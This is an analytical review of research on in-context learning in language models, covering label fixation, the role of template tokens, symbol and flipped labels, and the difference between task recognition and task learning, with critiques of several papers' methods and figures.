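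The comparisons above cover only the candidate labels and leave out the probability the model gives to everything else. Liu also measured that probability in *In-Context Fixation*, where eight "cat" labels made models fail on descriptions of dogs, such as "barks, fetches sticks". Accuracy also fell below 15% in three of the models on similar tasks about sentiment, temperature and size. Pythia models showed the same collapse when the labels were "dog" and the descriptions were of cats.

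A four-way version of the dog-and-cat task, with "bird" and "fish" as further options, is more informative, because it separates the probability of the right word from its rank among the options. The results below are for descriptions of dogs:

| Labels in the eight demonstrations | Probability of "dog": Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, range over the three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
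| No demonstrations | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 80–95% |
| Balanced | 33% | 56% | 82% | 78–92% |
| All "cat" | 5% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| "Cat", "bird" and "fish" only | 4% | 35% | 41% | 1–46% |

With no demonstrations, the models already ranked "dog" above the other three animals in at least 80% of cases, although they gave the word almost no probability. Presumably some other continuation, such as more description, was more likely. Balanced demonstrations raised the probability of "dog" more than a hundredfold but hardly changed the accuracy, except that Llama's fell from 95% to 78%. This is a nearly pure case of demonstrations supplying the label set and the format for a task the model can already do. Scoring only the four options would hide the large improvement that appears when the model writes freely.

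Liu's stronger interpretation is that a model treats the words in the label position as the complete list of permitted answers. The main evidence is an experiment with nonsense labels on four models. When all eight demonstrations had the label "foo", the models gave "foo" more than 92% of the probability. When the labels varied among "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", those five words together received 42 to 67%, and "dog" received less than 0.2%. Liu shuffled the words among the demonstrations, so there was no input-label pairing to learn.

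The demonstrated words clearly receive a great deal of probability, but it is less clear that they make the right answer less likely. In the four-way task, "dog" had no more than about 0.2% even without demonstrations, so the nonsense labels may have left its probability unchanged. It would be better to test whether "dog" still ranked above "cat" under nonsense labels, but Liu gives only the probability of "dog" for this condition.

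The last row of the table also suggests that models don't always treat the demonstrated labels as a closed list. No demonstration there had the label "dog", but Llama and Qwen still gave it 35% and 41%. They seem to have inferred that the answer should be an animal, but not necessarily one that the prompt had used as a label. Only Pythia-1B behaved roughly as if the demonstrated labels were the only options. Labels can also convey more than the permitted answers. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) found that when arbitrary labels are paired consistently with classes, base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters retrieve the label that matches the class of the new input.

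Models also copy the wording of the labels. When Liu used "very positive" and "very negative" as labels for a sentiment task, the probability that the answer would begin with "very" rose from under 0.1% to between 74% and 98%. With demonstrations labelled simply "positive", it was about 0.01%. So a model can adopt the wording of the labels even where something else determines whether it answers positive or negative.

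### Is a constant answer a mistake?

A run of identical labels is decent evidence that the answer is always the same. Suppose one task in a hundred has the constant answer "cat", and dogs and cats are equally common in the rest. Eight "cat" labels in a row are certain in a constant task and have a 1 in 256 chance in any other task. They raise the probability of a constant task from 1% to about 72%, though a single "dog" label would rule it out. This calculation makes Qwen3-8B's sudden collapse at the eighth "cat" label look less strange. Liu accepts that identical labels are strong evidence for a constant answer if one regards in-context learning as inference about the task.

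The strength of this evidence depends on the inputs, and Liu does not state how the demonstrations in this condition were built. If all eight described cats, every label was correct and the prompt contained no information about how to label a dog. Answering "cat" for a dog would then be a real failure. If some described dogs, the prompt showed dogs labeled "cat", and a model that gave the same answer was following the demonstrations. Liu briefly mentions reordering the same eight demonstrations, which suggests a fixed set with changed labels, but the paper includes no full prompt to confirm this.

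The effect of order is harder to justify as sensible inference, because the order of the examples should make no difference to someone working out the rule behind them. When seven demonstrations were labelled "cat" and one "dog", accuracy on dogs was 100% if the "dog" example came last and 0% if it came first. Order may also explain why results varied so widely with balanced labels, where Llama-3.2-1B averaged 51% with a standard deviation of 39 points.

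Liu recommends ending a prompt with one correctly labelled example that differs from the rest. The evidence for this is weak because Liu scored only descriptions of dogs. Accuracy on these rose from 0% to 100%, but a model that repeats the last label it saw would show the same rise and get every cat wrong. The initial 0% also sounds worse than it is, because a model that always answers "cat" would get 100% on cats and so average 50%, the same as guessing. Liu left out the cats because including them would have hidden the effect.

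There are other reasons for caution about *In-Context Fixation*. It has one author, and its tasks have as few as ten test items per class. The gap between balanced and identical labels for Pythia-1B on the dog-and-cat task appears as 56, 64 and 80 points in different parts of the paper. Calibration brought Pythia-1B from 0% back to 60% on that task. Liu attributes the remaining 40 points to an effect that calibration can't remove, but the same model scored only 56% with balanced labels in the main comparison.

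The effect persisted when the number of demonstrations rose from 8 to 16, at least in Pythia-1B. It also appeared in two instruction-tuned models when Liu gave them plain text. With the chat layout that such models normally receive, the gap shrank to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the pattern reversed in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Current assistants therefore may not behave like the small base models here.

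### Which parts of the text the model draws on

Removing part of a prompt shows whether the model depends on that part, but the model may use it only indirectly. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines this indirect use. A language model computes a list of numbers, called a representation, for every token. Through a process called attention, it uses the representations of earlier tokens to compute those of later ones. The representation of a plain word like "Answer:" can therefore contain information about the article before it.

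Bai and colleagues sorted the tokens of the demonstrations into three types:

- Template tokens, such as "Article:", "Answer:" and the line breaks after them.
- Stopwords, meaning punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".
- Content tokens, which are all the other words of the input.

They let the model process the whole prompt, and then blocked the test case from drawing on the representations of one or two of these types. The instruction, which names the possible categories, stayed visible throughout, as did the labels of the demonstrations. Each prompt had four demonstrations, and the tests covered six classification datasets. The averages below come from their results for four models of the LLaMA family, with 3 to 33 billion parameters:

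| What the test case could draw on, besides the instruction | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 30% |
| Labels and content tokens | 40% |
| Labels and stopwords | 59% |
| Labels and template tokens | 69% |
| Everything | 71% |

The template tokens thus gave a gain of 39.8 points over no demonstrations, compared with 10.7 for the content tokens, although there are far more content tokens. The labels probably account for part of both gains, since they were visible in every condition that had demonstrations. Without demonstrations, the 13-billion-parameter model scored only 18% on two-way sentiment and 0% on three of the other datasets, so it was probably answering with words outside the label set. Much of the improvement may have come from answering in the right form, as with the dog descriptions.

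The content words still matter. When Bai and colleagues deleted them from the prompt, instead of only hiding their representations from the test case, average accuracy was 5.5 to 17.9 points lower, depending on the model. Information from the articles had evidently reached the template and stopword tokens before the model used those tokens to process the test case. The loss is similar in size to the 3 to 16 points that Min and colleagues found when they replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences.

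The evidence that the template is indispensable is weaker. In the main results, hiding only the template tokens lowered accuracy by 31 points on average. But the 3-billion-parameter model's six scores in this condition are identical to its scores with the stopwords hidden as well, which is hard to explain if the stopwords were visible. In a second run with a longer list of stopwords, reported in the full version of the paper, the average loss was only about 12 points. The longer list should make no difference in this condition, since all the words of the articles stay visible with either list.

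The line break may account for some of this discrepancy. Bai and colleagues counted it as both a template token and a stopword, and in the main experiment they hid it whenever they hid either type. When they left it visible, accuracy was much higher. Much of the apparent importance of "Article:" and "Answer:" may therefore come from the line break, which separates one piece from the next.

They also deleted the template words from the whole prompt, including the test case, and accuracy fell to 0% for every model and dataset. This mostly shows that the model had no cue to answer. Restoring the template's last token after the test case returned the results to their original level.

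Changing the template words is a more useful test than deleting them. In one version, Bai and colleagues replaced "Article:" and "Answer:" with meaningless strings of letters, and used the same strings in every demonstration. In another, the strings changed from one demonstration to the next:

| Model | Normal template | Same strings throughout | Changing strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0% | 52.6% | 38.8% |
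| LLaMA 7B | 74.8% | 15.5% | 11.6% |
| LLaMA 13B | 70.4% | 49.3% | 24.3% |
| LLaMA 33B | 81.6% | 68.2% | 64.2% |

Both the meaning of the template words and their repetition helped every model, but the size of the benefit varied widely between models. The 7-billion-parameter model scored only 11.4% on two-way sentiment, while the largest model kept most of its accuracy even when the strings kept changing. The instruction still named the categories, so the models never had to infer the task from the demonstrations alone.

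Newer models may depend less on the template. Bai and colleagues also ran Gemma 3 4B, released in 2025, on three of the datasets. It averaged 85.6% when the words of the articles were hidden from the test case but the labels and template tokens were visible, and 81.4% when only the template tokens were hidden.

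## Learning a new pairing from arbitrary symbols

When the labels are arbitrary symbols such as "foo" and "bar", a model's semantic prior doesn't indicate which one to choose, so the model has to learn from the prompt which label follows the good reviews.

We can tell that a model used the pairing only from how often it picks the right word. Answering with either of the two words isn't enough, because Liu's models also favoured nonsense words that the prompt attached to descriptions at random.

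### Recognising a known task and learning a new one

Pan and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model can use demonstrations. In task recognition, it works out which familiar task the prompt contains and then answers from its semantic prior. In task learning, it picks up a mapping from inputs to labels that it did not meet in pre-training. They define recognition with an equation. In the notation used earlier, a model that only recognises tasks satisfies

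P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x) = P(y | {x₁, …, xₖ}, {y₁, …, yₖ}, x)

On the left, the model gets each review with its label, while on the right it gets the same reviews and labels without the pairing. If the two sides are equal, shuffling the labels among the reviews cannot change the model's answer.

The equation also shows why Pan and colleagues draw a new random code for every prompt. Two prompts can contain the same eight good and eight bad reviews, with "1" meaning good and "0" meaning bad in one prompt and the reverse in the other. Taken separately, the reviews and the labels are the same in both prompts, so a model that only recognises tasks must give the same answer to both. That answer is right under one code and wrong under the other. If a coin toss decides the code, the model's accuracy is exactly 50%, however well it understands film reviews. With a fixed code, the association between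 "0" and "negative" could have raised its accuracy well above 50% without any learning.

This argument holds only if each label appears equally often. If 14 of 16 posts are harmless, a model could guess from the counts alone that the more frequent symbol means "harmless". Pan and colleagues draw their demonstrations at random from the training data, and five of their 16 datasets are about hate speech, where the classes are often very uneven. Some of their symbol-label accuracy may therefore come from label frequencies. Wei and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same number of demonstrations for each class.

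### Three kinds of labels on 16 datasets

Pan and colleagues compared gold, random and symbol labels on four types of task: sentiment, hate speech, topic or stance, and the relation between two sentences. They used GPT-3 at four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, LLaMA from 7 to 65 billion, and OPT, an open family of models, from 350 million to 66 billion. Each prompt had 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations, and each type of task had three templates. The paper's tables for individual datasets repeat values from one dataset to the next, apparently because of a copying error, so the averages are more reliable.

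With random labels, average accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew and as the number of demonstrations rose, but it was still better than guessing. Even with 350 million parameters and eight demonstrations, accuracy was about 10 points above chance for GPT-3 and 5 for OPT.

Small models mostly scored lower with symbol labels than with random labels, and more demonstrations hardly helped. In large models, accuracy with symbol labels rose with the number of demonstrations, and with 32, the largest models scored well above their random-label accuracy. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their gold-label accuracy with only 16 demonstrations. LLaMA-65B also improved but stayed below its gold-label accuracy.

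Pan and colleagues conclude that models of all sizes recognise tasks about equally well, while task learning appears only in large ones. The symbol prompts have one disadvantage compared with the random-label prompts, because they lack wording such as "The sentiment is", which reveals the task. The largest models still did better with symbols than with random labels.

The claim that recognition doesn't grow is weaker, because accuracy with random labels measures recognition alone only if models ignore the pairing. The losses that Kossen and colleagues found show that capable models use the pairing, so a random one misleads them. A larger model might recognise the task better but also be misled more by random labels, and the two effects could cancel out, leaving accuracy flat.

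Symbol labels helped less on inference tasks, where the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, than on sentiment, and accuracy rose less steeply with model size. Pan and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, and suggest that a model relies more on natural wording and prior knowledge when a task is harder. Another likely factor is that the symbol prompts don't describe what the labels stand for. A review's most obvious property is whether it is favourable, but pairs of sentences labelled "0" or "1" might differ in topic, length or shared words, and a model has to work out from a few examples that the label depends on whether one sentence follows from the other.

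### Foo and bar

Wei and colleagues ran a similar test on seven datasets, with 16 demonstrations per class and 100 test cases for each dataset. They used OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex (a family trained on code) and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM. Replacing the ordinary labels with "foo" and "bar" reduced accuracy much more in small models than in large ones. The largest Codex model, code-davinci-002, averaged 84% accuracy with symbol labels across six simple prompt formats. In that model, numbers, letters and names of fruit worked about as well as "foo" and "bar", and so did swapping which symbol stood for which label.

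With eight demonstrations per class, models differed especially sharply on two datasets. On the inference dataset RTE, PaLM scored close to guessing at 8 and 62 billion parameters but well above it at 540 billion. On ETHOS, a hate-speech dataset, PaLM's score had already jumped at 62 billion. The two smaller Codex models scored near guessing on both datasets, while the largest scored above 80%. On easier datasets such as SST-2, even small models could beat guessing with few demonstrations.

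At least part of the jump on RTE may reflect a better understanding of sentences rather than a new ability to learn a pairing. RTE also requires a model to tell whether one sentence follows from another, and the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on it even with ordinary labels. A model that can't do the task with helpful label words is unlikely to do it with unhelpful ones.

The two papers report different results for that same GPT-3 model, called davinci. Pan and colleagues found that it was as accurate with symbols as with gold labels. Wei and colleagues found that on many tasks it lost more accuracy than any smaller GPT-3 model when they switched to "foo" and "bar", and they group it with the small models despite its 175 billion parameters. The results may differ because the papers share only some datasets and Pan and colleagues' main results use numbers as labels. Pan and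 colleagues also found that numbers and letters worked better in davinci than characters such as "@" and "#", so the choice of symbols may matter more in some models than in code-davinci-002. Whatever the cause, size alone doesn't determine whether a model can use an arbitrary code.

The words around the symbols also matter. When Wei and colleagues replaced "Input" and "Output" with task-specific wording, such as "Review" and "Sentiment", the smallest Codex model did worse on all three datasets they tried, while the largest was hardly affected. They suggest that such wording makes a small model more likely to revert to its semantic prior.

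Instruction tuning generally raised scores with symbol labels, although it made models less likely to follow flipped ones. Flan-PaLM with 8 billion parameters beat PaLM of the same size by 9.6 points on average over six datasets, and by 28 points on SST-2. On a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, Flan-PaLM did 23 points worse. Wei and colleagues take the average gain as a sign that instruction tuning improves the learning of pairings. The tuning could also have made the model better at judging reviews, since it consists of ordinary language tasks. With only one demonstration per class, Flan-PaLM scored close to 0% on most datasets, far below chance. Wei and colleagues suspect it was answering with words other than "foo" and "bar".

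### Learning only a two-word code

Success with symbols shows that a model used the pairing, but not that it learned the task from the demonstrations. It may recognise that the inputs are film reviews, judge each one as it always would, and learn only that "bar" stands for "positive" and the other symbol for "negative".

Pan and colleagues concede in their discussion of limitations that models may map the patterns in the prompt back to concepts from pre-training, and that one could regard this as an advanced form of task recognition. Their equation doesn't resolve the problem, because a model that learns a two-word code uses the pairing and so fails the test for pure recognition, even if everything it knows about reviews comes from pre-training.

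A simple calculation shows how little such a model would need from the prompt. Suppose it judges reviews correctly with probability q and independently each time. It compares its own judgements of the demonstrations with their symbols, adopts whichever code fits the majority, and applies it to the new review. Its expected accuracy, calculated from these assumptions, is:

| Demonstrations | Judges 90% of inputs correctly | Judges 60% correctly |
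|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 52% |
| 5 | 89% | 54% |
| 15 | 90% | 56% |
| 31 | 90% | 57% |

Five demonstrations are enough to establish the code on an easy task, but on a hard one accuracy rises slowly and stays low, much like the flatter results on inference tasks. So a model that learns only the code can produce the contrast Pan and colleagues saw between sentiment and inference.

Real models need more demonstrations than this ideal decoder. Kossen and colleagues replaced the labels with "A" and "B" and found that models learned both directions of the code with similar ease, but more slowly than the ordinary labels. If a model is slow to settle on a code, its accuracy will keep rising with 16 or 32 demonstrations even though it learns nothing more about the task. A rising accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence of task learning in the stronger sense.

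One of Wei and colleagues' smaller experiments gives a hint about what models pick up. They took the demonstrations from one collection of film reviews and the test cases from another, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, and labelled both with symbols. The figures are for four InstructGPT models:

| Demonstrations → test cases | ada | babbage | curie | davinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → SST-2 | 80% | 91% | 94% | 93% |
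| SST-2 → Rotten Tomatoes | 54% | 63% | 90% | 93% |
| Rotten Tomatoes → SST-2 | 44% | 61% | 90% | 92% |

If a model has learned that "bar" means a favourable review, switching to a different collection of reviews should make little difference. The two larger models fit this pattern. The two smaller ones lost 26 to 36 points, so they may have relied on something narrower than sentiment, such as wording typical of one collection, or the change of style may have confused them. Oddly, the models that do best with symbols also look most like they are recognising sentiment and learning which symbol stands for it.

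*In-Context Learning for Robots*, a 2026 survey, goes beyond the two-way split between recognition and learning by separating choosing a familiar task, combining familiar relations, and inferring an unfamiliar rule. A robot that already has one routine for the left bin and another for the right needs an example only to choose between them. It has more to work out if it must combine, for the first time, a colour rule and an order rule that it knows separately. Film reviews with symbol labels are close to the first case, because the categories are familiar and only their names are new.

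### Changing the inputs as well

A possible remedy is to make the inputs unfamiliar too. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, also object that a model given symbol labels can still recognise the task because the reviews remain readable. They replace part of the vocabulary in the inputs and leave the labels unchanged.

Their reversible cipher replaces each affected word with the same other word every time, so every "love" might become "today". The irreversible version picks a new random replacement for each occurrence. Both versions change the same words, so the clues that help a model recognise the task should be about equally strong. Only the reversible version has a pattern that a model can learn from the prompt, and Fang and colleagues use the difference in accuracy between the two as their measure of task learning.

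With 20 demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.3% on Amazon product reviews under the reversible cipher and 64.7% under the irreversible one. The difference grew to 10.1 points with 50 demonstrations. The average difference at 20 demonstrations, calculated from the paper's results, was only about 3 points across all four datasets and four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It was largest on sentiment and almost absent on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, where the cipher changed only a tenth of the vocabulary. Llama 3.1 70B scored higher than the 8B model under both ciphers, but the gap between the ciphers was no larger.

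This last result seems to conflict with the idea that task learning depends on size. Deciphering words and learning label codes may be different abilities. Larger models may also have done better in the symbol experiments partly because they understood the inputs better.

Models could produce the gap without decoding the cipher. Fang and colleagues choose demonstrations that contain the test case's replaced words. If the reviews containing "today" are mostly positive, a model can associate "today" with "positive" without working out that it stands for "love". Fang and colleagues also searched the models' internal representations for signs of decoding and describe the trends as promising but weak. Even the simpler association would count as learning from the pairing, since pre-training gives no reason to connect "today" with a good product.

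In 2023, Wei and colleagues combined symbol labels with scrambled inputs, replacing a growing share of the words within each prompt with other words. Small models did no better than guessing once 25 to 50% of the words had changed. Large models' performance declined steadily and usually fell to the level of guessing at 75 to 100%. With every word replaced, even the largest models did no better than guessing on almost every dataset.

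So the success with "foo" and "bar" depended on readable inputs. The two-word-code explanation predicts this, but the result doesn't rule out the alternative. As Wei and colleagues point out, 32 short texts full of meaningless words hardly contain enough information for any learner to find the rule. People who learn a new category from a few examples also use what they know about the things in it.

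### Tasks whose answers are not in the training data

A cleaner test uses a distinction that a model cannot already know. Kossen and colleagues built one from private Slack messages between two of the paper's authors, where the model has to identify the author of each message. They took the last 151 messages and removed 42, such as bare links and meeting notes. This left 58 messages by one person and 51 by the other, which they cut to at most 200 characters and presented in random order.

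A typical message reads "Would 10.30am on Tuesday work?" Recognising the task as author identification isn't enough to answer it, because pre-training can't have taught the model which of these two people writes in which way, though it may have learned that people differ in how they write. Always naming the more frequent author would be right 53% of the time (58 out of 109).

All the LLaMa-2 models did better than guessing. Their accuracy improved with more demonstrations, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Of the other models Kossen and colleagues tried, only Falcon-7B-Instruct failed to beat guessing. The objection about a two-word code does not apply here, because the answer isn't available from pre-training and the model has to learn from the prompt what separates the two categories.

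The models may have learned something less impressive than a writing style. When one person sent several messages in a row, Kossen and colleagues counted each as a separate case, so a test message could continue a thought from one of the demonstrations, and a model could match the two by topic. The dataset is also small, covers only one pair of people, and is not public, partly so that future models can't train on it. These points limit what one can say about the rule the models learned, but they don't weaken the conclusion that it came from the demonstrations.

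The other candidate is Wei and colleagues' test with numbers. Each input is a list of N whole numbers between 1 and 1,000. The experimenters choose N weights, multiply each number by its weight and add up the results. Lists whose weighted sum is above a threshold get one label, and the rest get the other. The prompt contains 16 lists of each kind but neither the weights nor the threshold.

At N = 16, the largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points, and the smaller ones by no more than 9. With 100 test cases, chance can easily produce a deviation of nearly 10 points, so only the largest model clearly succeeded. It could still do the task at N = 64. PaLM models of all sizes could do the task up to at least N = 8, and performance differed little between 8 and 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues therefore conclude that size alone doesn't produce this ability and that some other, unknown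 difference between the Codex models must matter. No model beat a support vector machine, a standard classification algorithm.

There is a shortcut for problems of this kind, even though they seem to escape the objection because they are freshly drawn and no text on the internet contains their answers. The published procedure appears to draw the weights from the same range as the numbers, which would make all the weights positive, so lists of large numbers would tend to have large weighted sums. A reader could learn from the prompt only which label goes with large numbers, then check whether the unweighted total of the new list is above average. For N = 16, this reader would be right about 71% of the time, assuming the sums follow a normal distribution. The best model scored about 69%.

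"Large" and "small" are familiar ideas, so this reader has also learned only a two-word code. The model may have done something better, but we can't tell from the score. Weights with mixed signs would remove the shortcut.

| Test | What the model may already know | What it must get from the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with symbols | which reviews are favourable | which symbol means favourable |
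| Inference with symbols | whether one sentence follows from another | that this is the relevant question, and the code |
| Reviews in a reversible cipher | the meaning of the unchanged words | what the replaced words mean, or which label they go with |
| Lists of numbers | which numbers are large | the code, and for high accuracy the threshold and weights |
| Private messages | that people write differently | what distinguishes these two people |

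The private messages are thus the best evidence that a language model can learn a new distinction from its prompt, and not just new names for an old one. But they come from one small dataset, so they only weakly support a general claim.

### Symbol labels in recent models

A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no symbol-label experiment on a current frontier model. The available work covers small models and suggests that the size thresholds reported in 2023 are out of date. Gao and Gao found in 2026 that base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters can retrieve the right arbitrary label, while Pan and colleagues saw little sign of task learning at that size. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes the two processes to different attention heads, the units that carry information between positions in the text.

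Label meanings can still matter on practical tasks. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) compares meaningful labels with abstract ones when language models detect illicit promotion online. In one setting, the model came to rely more on the pairing in the demonstrations than on the meanings of the label words. In another, meaningful labels worked much better than abstract ones at every number of demonstrations, although abstract labels did better than a prompt with no demonstrations. The paper attributes this gap to the more complex mapping that the model must learn from scratch when the labels are abstract.

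The number of categories could contribute to such differences. Two labels allow only two codes, but six allow 720. With six, the prompt must include an example of nearly every category to determine the whole code, so more demonstrations are needed even if the model can distinguish the categories perfectly.

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model needs more examples to learn which symbol stands for which category or has misidentified the categories themselves. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) takes a more direct approach by defining a task's concept in advance as a set of components and testing which of them a model recovers from the demonstrations. For film reviews with symbol labels, such a test could check separately whether the model has inferred that the label depends on the reviewer's opinion and whether it has learned that "bar" means a positive opinion.

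## Flipped labels against the ordinary meaning of the label words

A model's semantic prior doesn't help it with symbol labels, but it makes flipped labels harder to learn. Wei and colleagues found that the same models almost always did better with symbols than with flipped labels. The gap reached 74 points for text-curie-001, a mid-sized InstructGPT model, on the SST-2 film reviews. That model could evidently learn from its prompt what arbitrary labels stood for, so its difficulty with flipped labels must have come mostly from the ordinary meaning of the label words.

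### Raising the share of flipped labels

Wei and colleagues put 32 demonstrations in each prompt and flipped the labels on a growing share of them. They left the test labels unchanged, so low accuracy means the model followed the flipped labels.

The accuracy of text-davinci-002, the largest InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% with no flipped labels to 22.5% with all of them flipped. The accuracy of PaLM models fell to as low as 31%. Small models' accuracy hardly changed, and often stayed above 50% when every label was flipped.

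The 22.5% is easier to interpret with the mixed reader from the first section, which follows the pairing on a share s of the cases and its semantic prior on the rest. If its accuracy with gold labels is a, its accuracy with flipped labels is

a − s(2a − 1)

With a = 0.903 and a flipped-label accuracy of 0.225, s is about 0.84. On these assumptions, text-davinci-002 followed the demonstrations in about five cases out of six. A model that always followed them would have had an accuracy of 0.097.

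With a quarter of the labels flipped, 24 of the 32 are still correct, and a good learner should treat the other eight as mistakes. With half flipped, the labels carry no information. The prompt favours the reversed labels only when more than half are flipped, so a fall in accuracy before then shows that the model is sensitive to noise, not that it has learned to reverse the labels.

### Does the ability come with size?

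Wei and colleagues conclude that only sufficiently large models can override the semantic prior. Their GPT-3 results don't fit this conclusion well. With every label flipped, the GPT-3 models' accuracy fell to the level of guessing but not significantly below it, so they count even the largest of these models as "small". This makes the claim partly circular, because a large model that fails to follow the flipped labels can be classed as small and so can't count against it.

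Part of the GPT-3 result has a simpler explanation, which is that even with gold labels the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on RTE and on QQP, which asks whether two questions are duplicates. The largest InstructGPT and Codex models scored above 80% on both. In the formula above, a = ½ gives an accuracy of ½ whatever s is, so these two datasets can't show whether GPT-3 followed the flip. They don't explain the whole result, though, because a model that gave the flipped label 90% of the time on the other four datasets would still have averaged about 23% accuracy across all six.

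The sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models are not public, and Wei and colleagues only assume that they increase in the order of the names. The steepest fall in the paper comes from a model of unknown size. PaLM provides cleaner evidence because its three sizes had the same training data and procedure. But Wei and colleagues describe the trend as weaker in PaLM and Codex than in InstructGPT, and three sizes are too few to locate a threshold.

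Results on individual datasets are also noisy, because 100 test cases leave a margin of error of about 10 points. Differences between neighbouring model sizes on a single dataset may therefore be due to chance. Averaging over five or six datasets shrinks the margin to about 4 points, so the 22.5% and the 31% are below guessing by more than the margin of error.

Results on the SUBJ dataset, whose sentences are labeled subjective or objective, contradict the size claim. Accuracy fell in every model, including the smallest. Wei and colleagues don't know why. Models may associate the word "subjective" only weakly with the sentences people call subjective, whereas they associate "positive" very strongly with praise. If so, small models can follow flipped labels when the association they must override is weak.

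### Small models since 2023

In 2025, Krishna Kumar tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight datasets, using up to eight demonstrations. Kumar concludes that few-shot prompts cannot override the meaning of label words in models of this size. The main evidence is a semantic override rate of zero for every model and dataset.

The formula for this rate counts an answer only if it is correct under both the flipped and the ordinary meanings of the labels. The rate is therefore zero by definition when two labels are swapped, as the first section explained, and also in the paper's tasks with three or four labels, because the rotation moves every label. The abstract instead describes the rate as correctness under the flipped meanings, which would be a useful measure.

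In the paper, 52.6% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers on SST-2 matched the flipped label after eight flipped demonstrations, as did 51.6% on IMDB, another set of film reviews. The table gives the share of SST-2 answers that were the opposite of the gold label, calculated from the paper's accuracies. Its first column of figures shows how often ordinary mistakes produce such answers.

| Model | 8 gold demonstrations | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
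|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 8% | 17% | 34% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 8% | 24% | 31% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6% | 22% | 35% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 9% | 28% | 32% | 44% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 8% | 13% | 19% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 7% | 15% | 27% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 16% | 21% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 9% | 12% | 15% | 18% |

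Flipped demonstrations changed the answers of every model, and in most models the effect was still growing quickly between four and eight demonstrations. Wei and colleagues used 32, so eight are too few to conclude that a model can't follow flipped labels. The effect also did not consistently rise or fall with model size, since the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model followed the flipped labels less than both the smaller and the larger Gemma model.

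A score near 50% is still ambiguous, because guessing gives the same result. Krishna Kumar calls the outputs incoherent and says they match neither the demonstrated labels nor the ordinary ones. On a two-label task, every scored answer matches exactly one of the two, but a model that switches between them could look like it is guessing. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 63%, which is better evidence that a model of this size can partly learn the reversed labels.

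Tasks with more than two labels help to separate learning from confusion, because a wrong answer need not be the demonstrated one. On AG News, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 86% with gold demonstrations to 44% with rotated ones. The model gave the demonstrated label 21% of the time and the other two wrong labels an average of about 18% each, so the demonstrations had mostly disrupted its answers without teaching it the rotation. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the demonstrated wrong label was again hardly more common than the other wrong label (24% against 22%). The difference was clear only on MNLI, a similar dataset (27% against 14%).

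Two features of the prompts also complicate the comparison with the 2023 results. Krishna Kumar's ordinary instruction, like the semantic prior, works against the flipped demonstrations. Prompts longer than 2,048 tokens lose their beginning, and IMDB reviews are long, so some prompts with eight of them may have lost the instruction and the first demonstrations.

Wang, Tse and Zhu reached almost the opposite conclusion about even smaller models. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), they tested seven models with roughly 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets, using between 4 and 32 demonstrations. Three of the models were transformers, the usual attention-based design. Two were state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text instead, and two combined both designs. The researchers used a fixed one-to-one mapping to replace every correct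 label with a wrong one in both the demonstrations and the test cases, so a high score meant that a model had followed the flipped labels.

All seven models scored higher with flipped demonstrations than with none, and the transformers gained most as more were added. The paper takes this as evidence that all of them can learn associations that contradict their training. But its baseline is a prompt with no demonstrations rather than guessing. Suppose a model labels 70% of posts correctly without demonstrations. Those answers match the flipped labels 30% of the time. If flipped demonstrations reduce the model to guessing, its score rises by 20 points to 50%, even though it has learned nothing.

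The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Both show that flipped demonstrations move small models away from their usual answers. Neither shows a small model reliably applying the flipped labels, though Krishna Kumar's tests are too short to rule out that one could.

### How training changes the result

Wei and colleagues found that Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, followed flipped labels less than PaLM did at every size and on every dataset. Even with all labels flipped, no Flan-PaLM model's average accuracy fell below random guessing. The same tuning had improved results with symbol labels, so they conclude that it strengthens both the model's ability to learn input-label pairings and its reliance on the ordinary meanings of labels, but that it strengthens the reliance more.

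Krishna Kumar's data allow a similar comparison between Llama 3.1 8B with and without instruction tuning. Averaged over the eight datasets, the base model scored 79.7% with eight gold demonstrations and the tuned one 79.3%. With flipped demonstrations, the base model fell to 47.2% and the tuned one to 52.8%. This difference is in the same direction as in PaLM, but it is small and reverses on two of the datasets.

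Instruction tuning doesn't always prevent a model from following flipped labels, though. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the model with the largest fall in accuracy, text-davinci-002, was instruction-tuned. The kind of tuning may matter. Flan-PaLM was trained on about 1,800 tasks with answers in natural language, and on such tasks the ordinary meaning of the label words is nearly always the right one to use. OpenAI's models were trained differently, but no published comparison isolates the effect of that difference.

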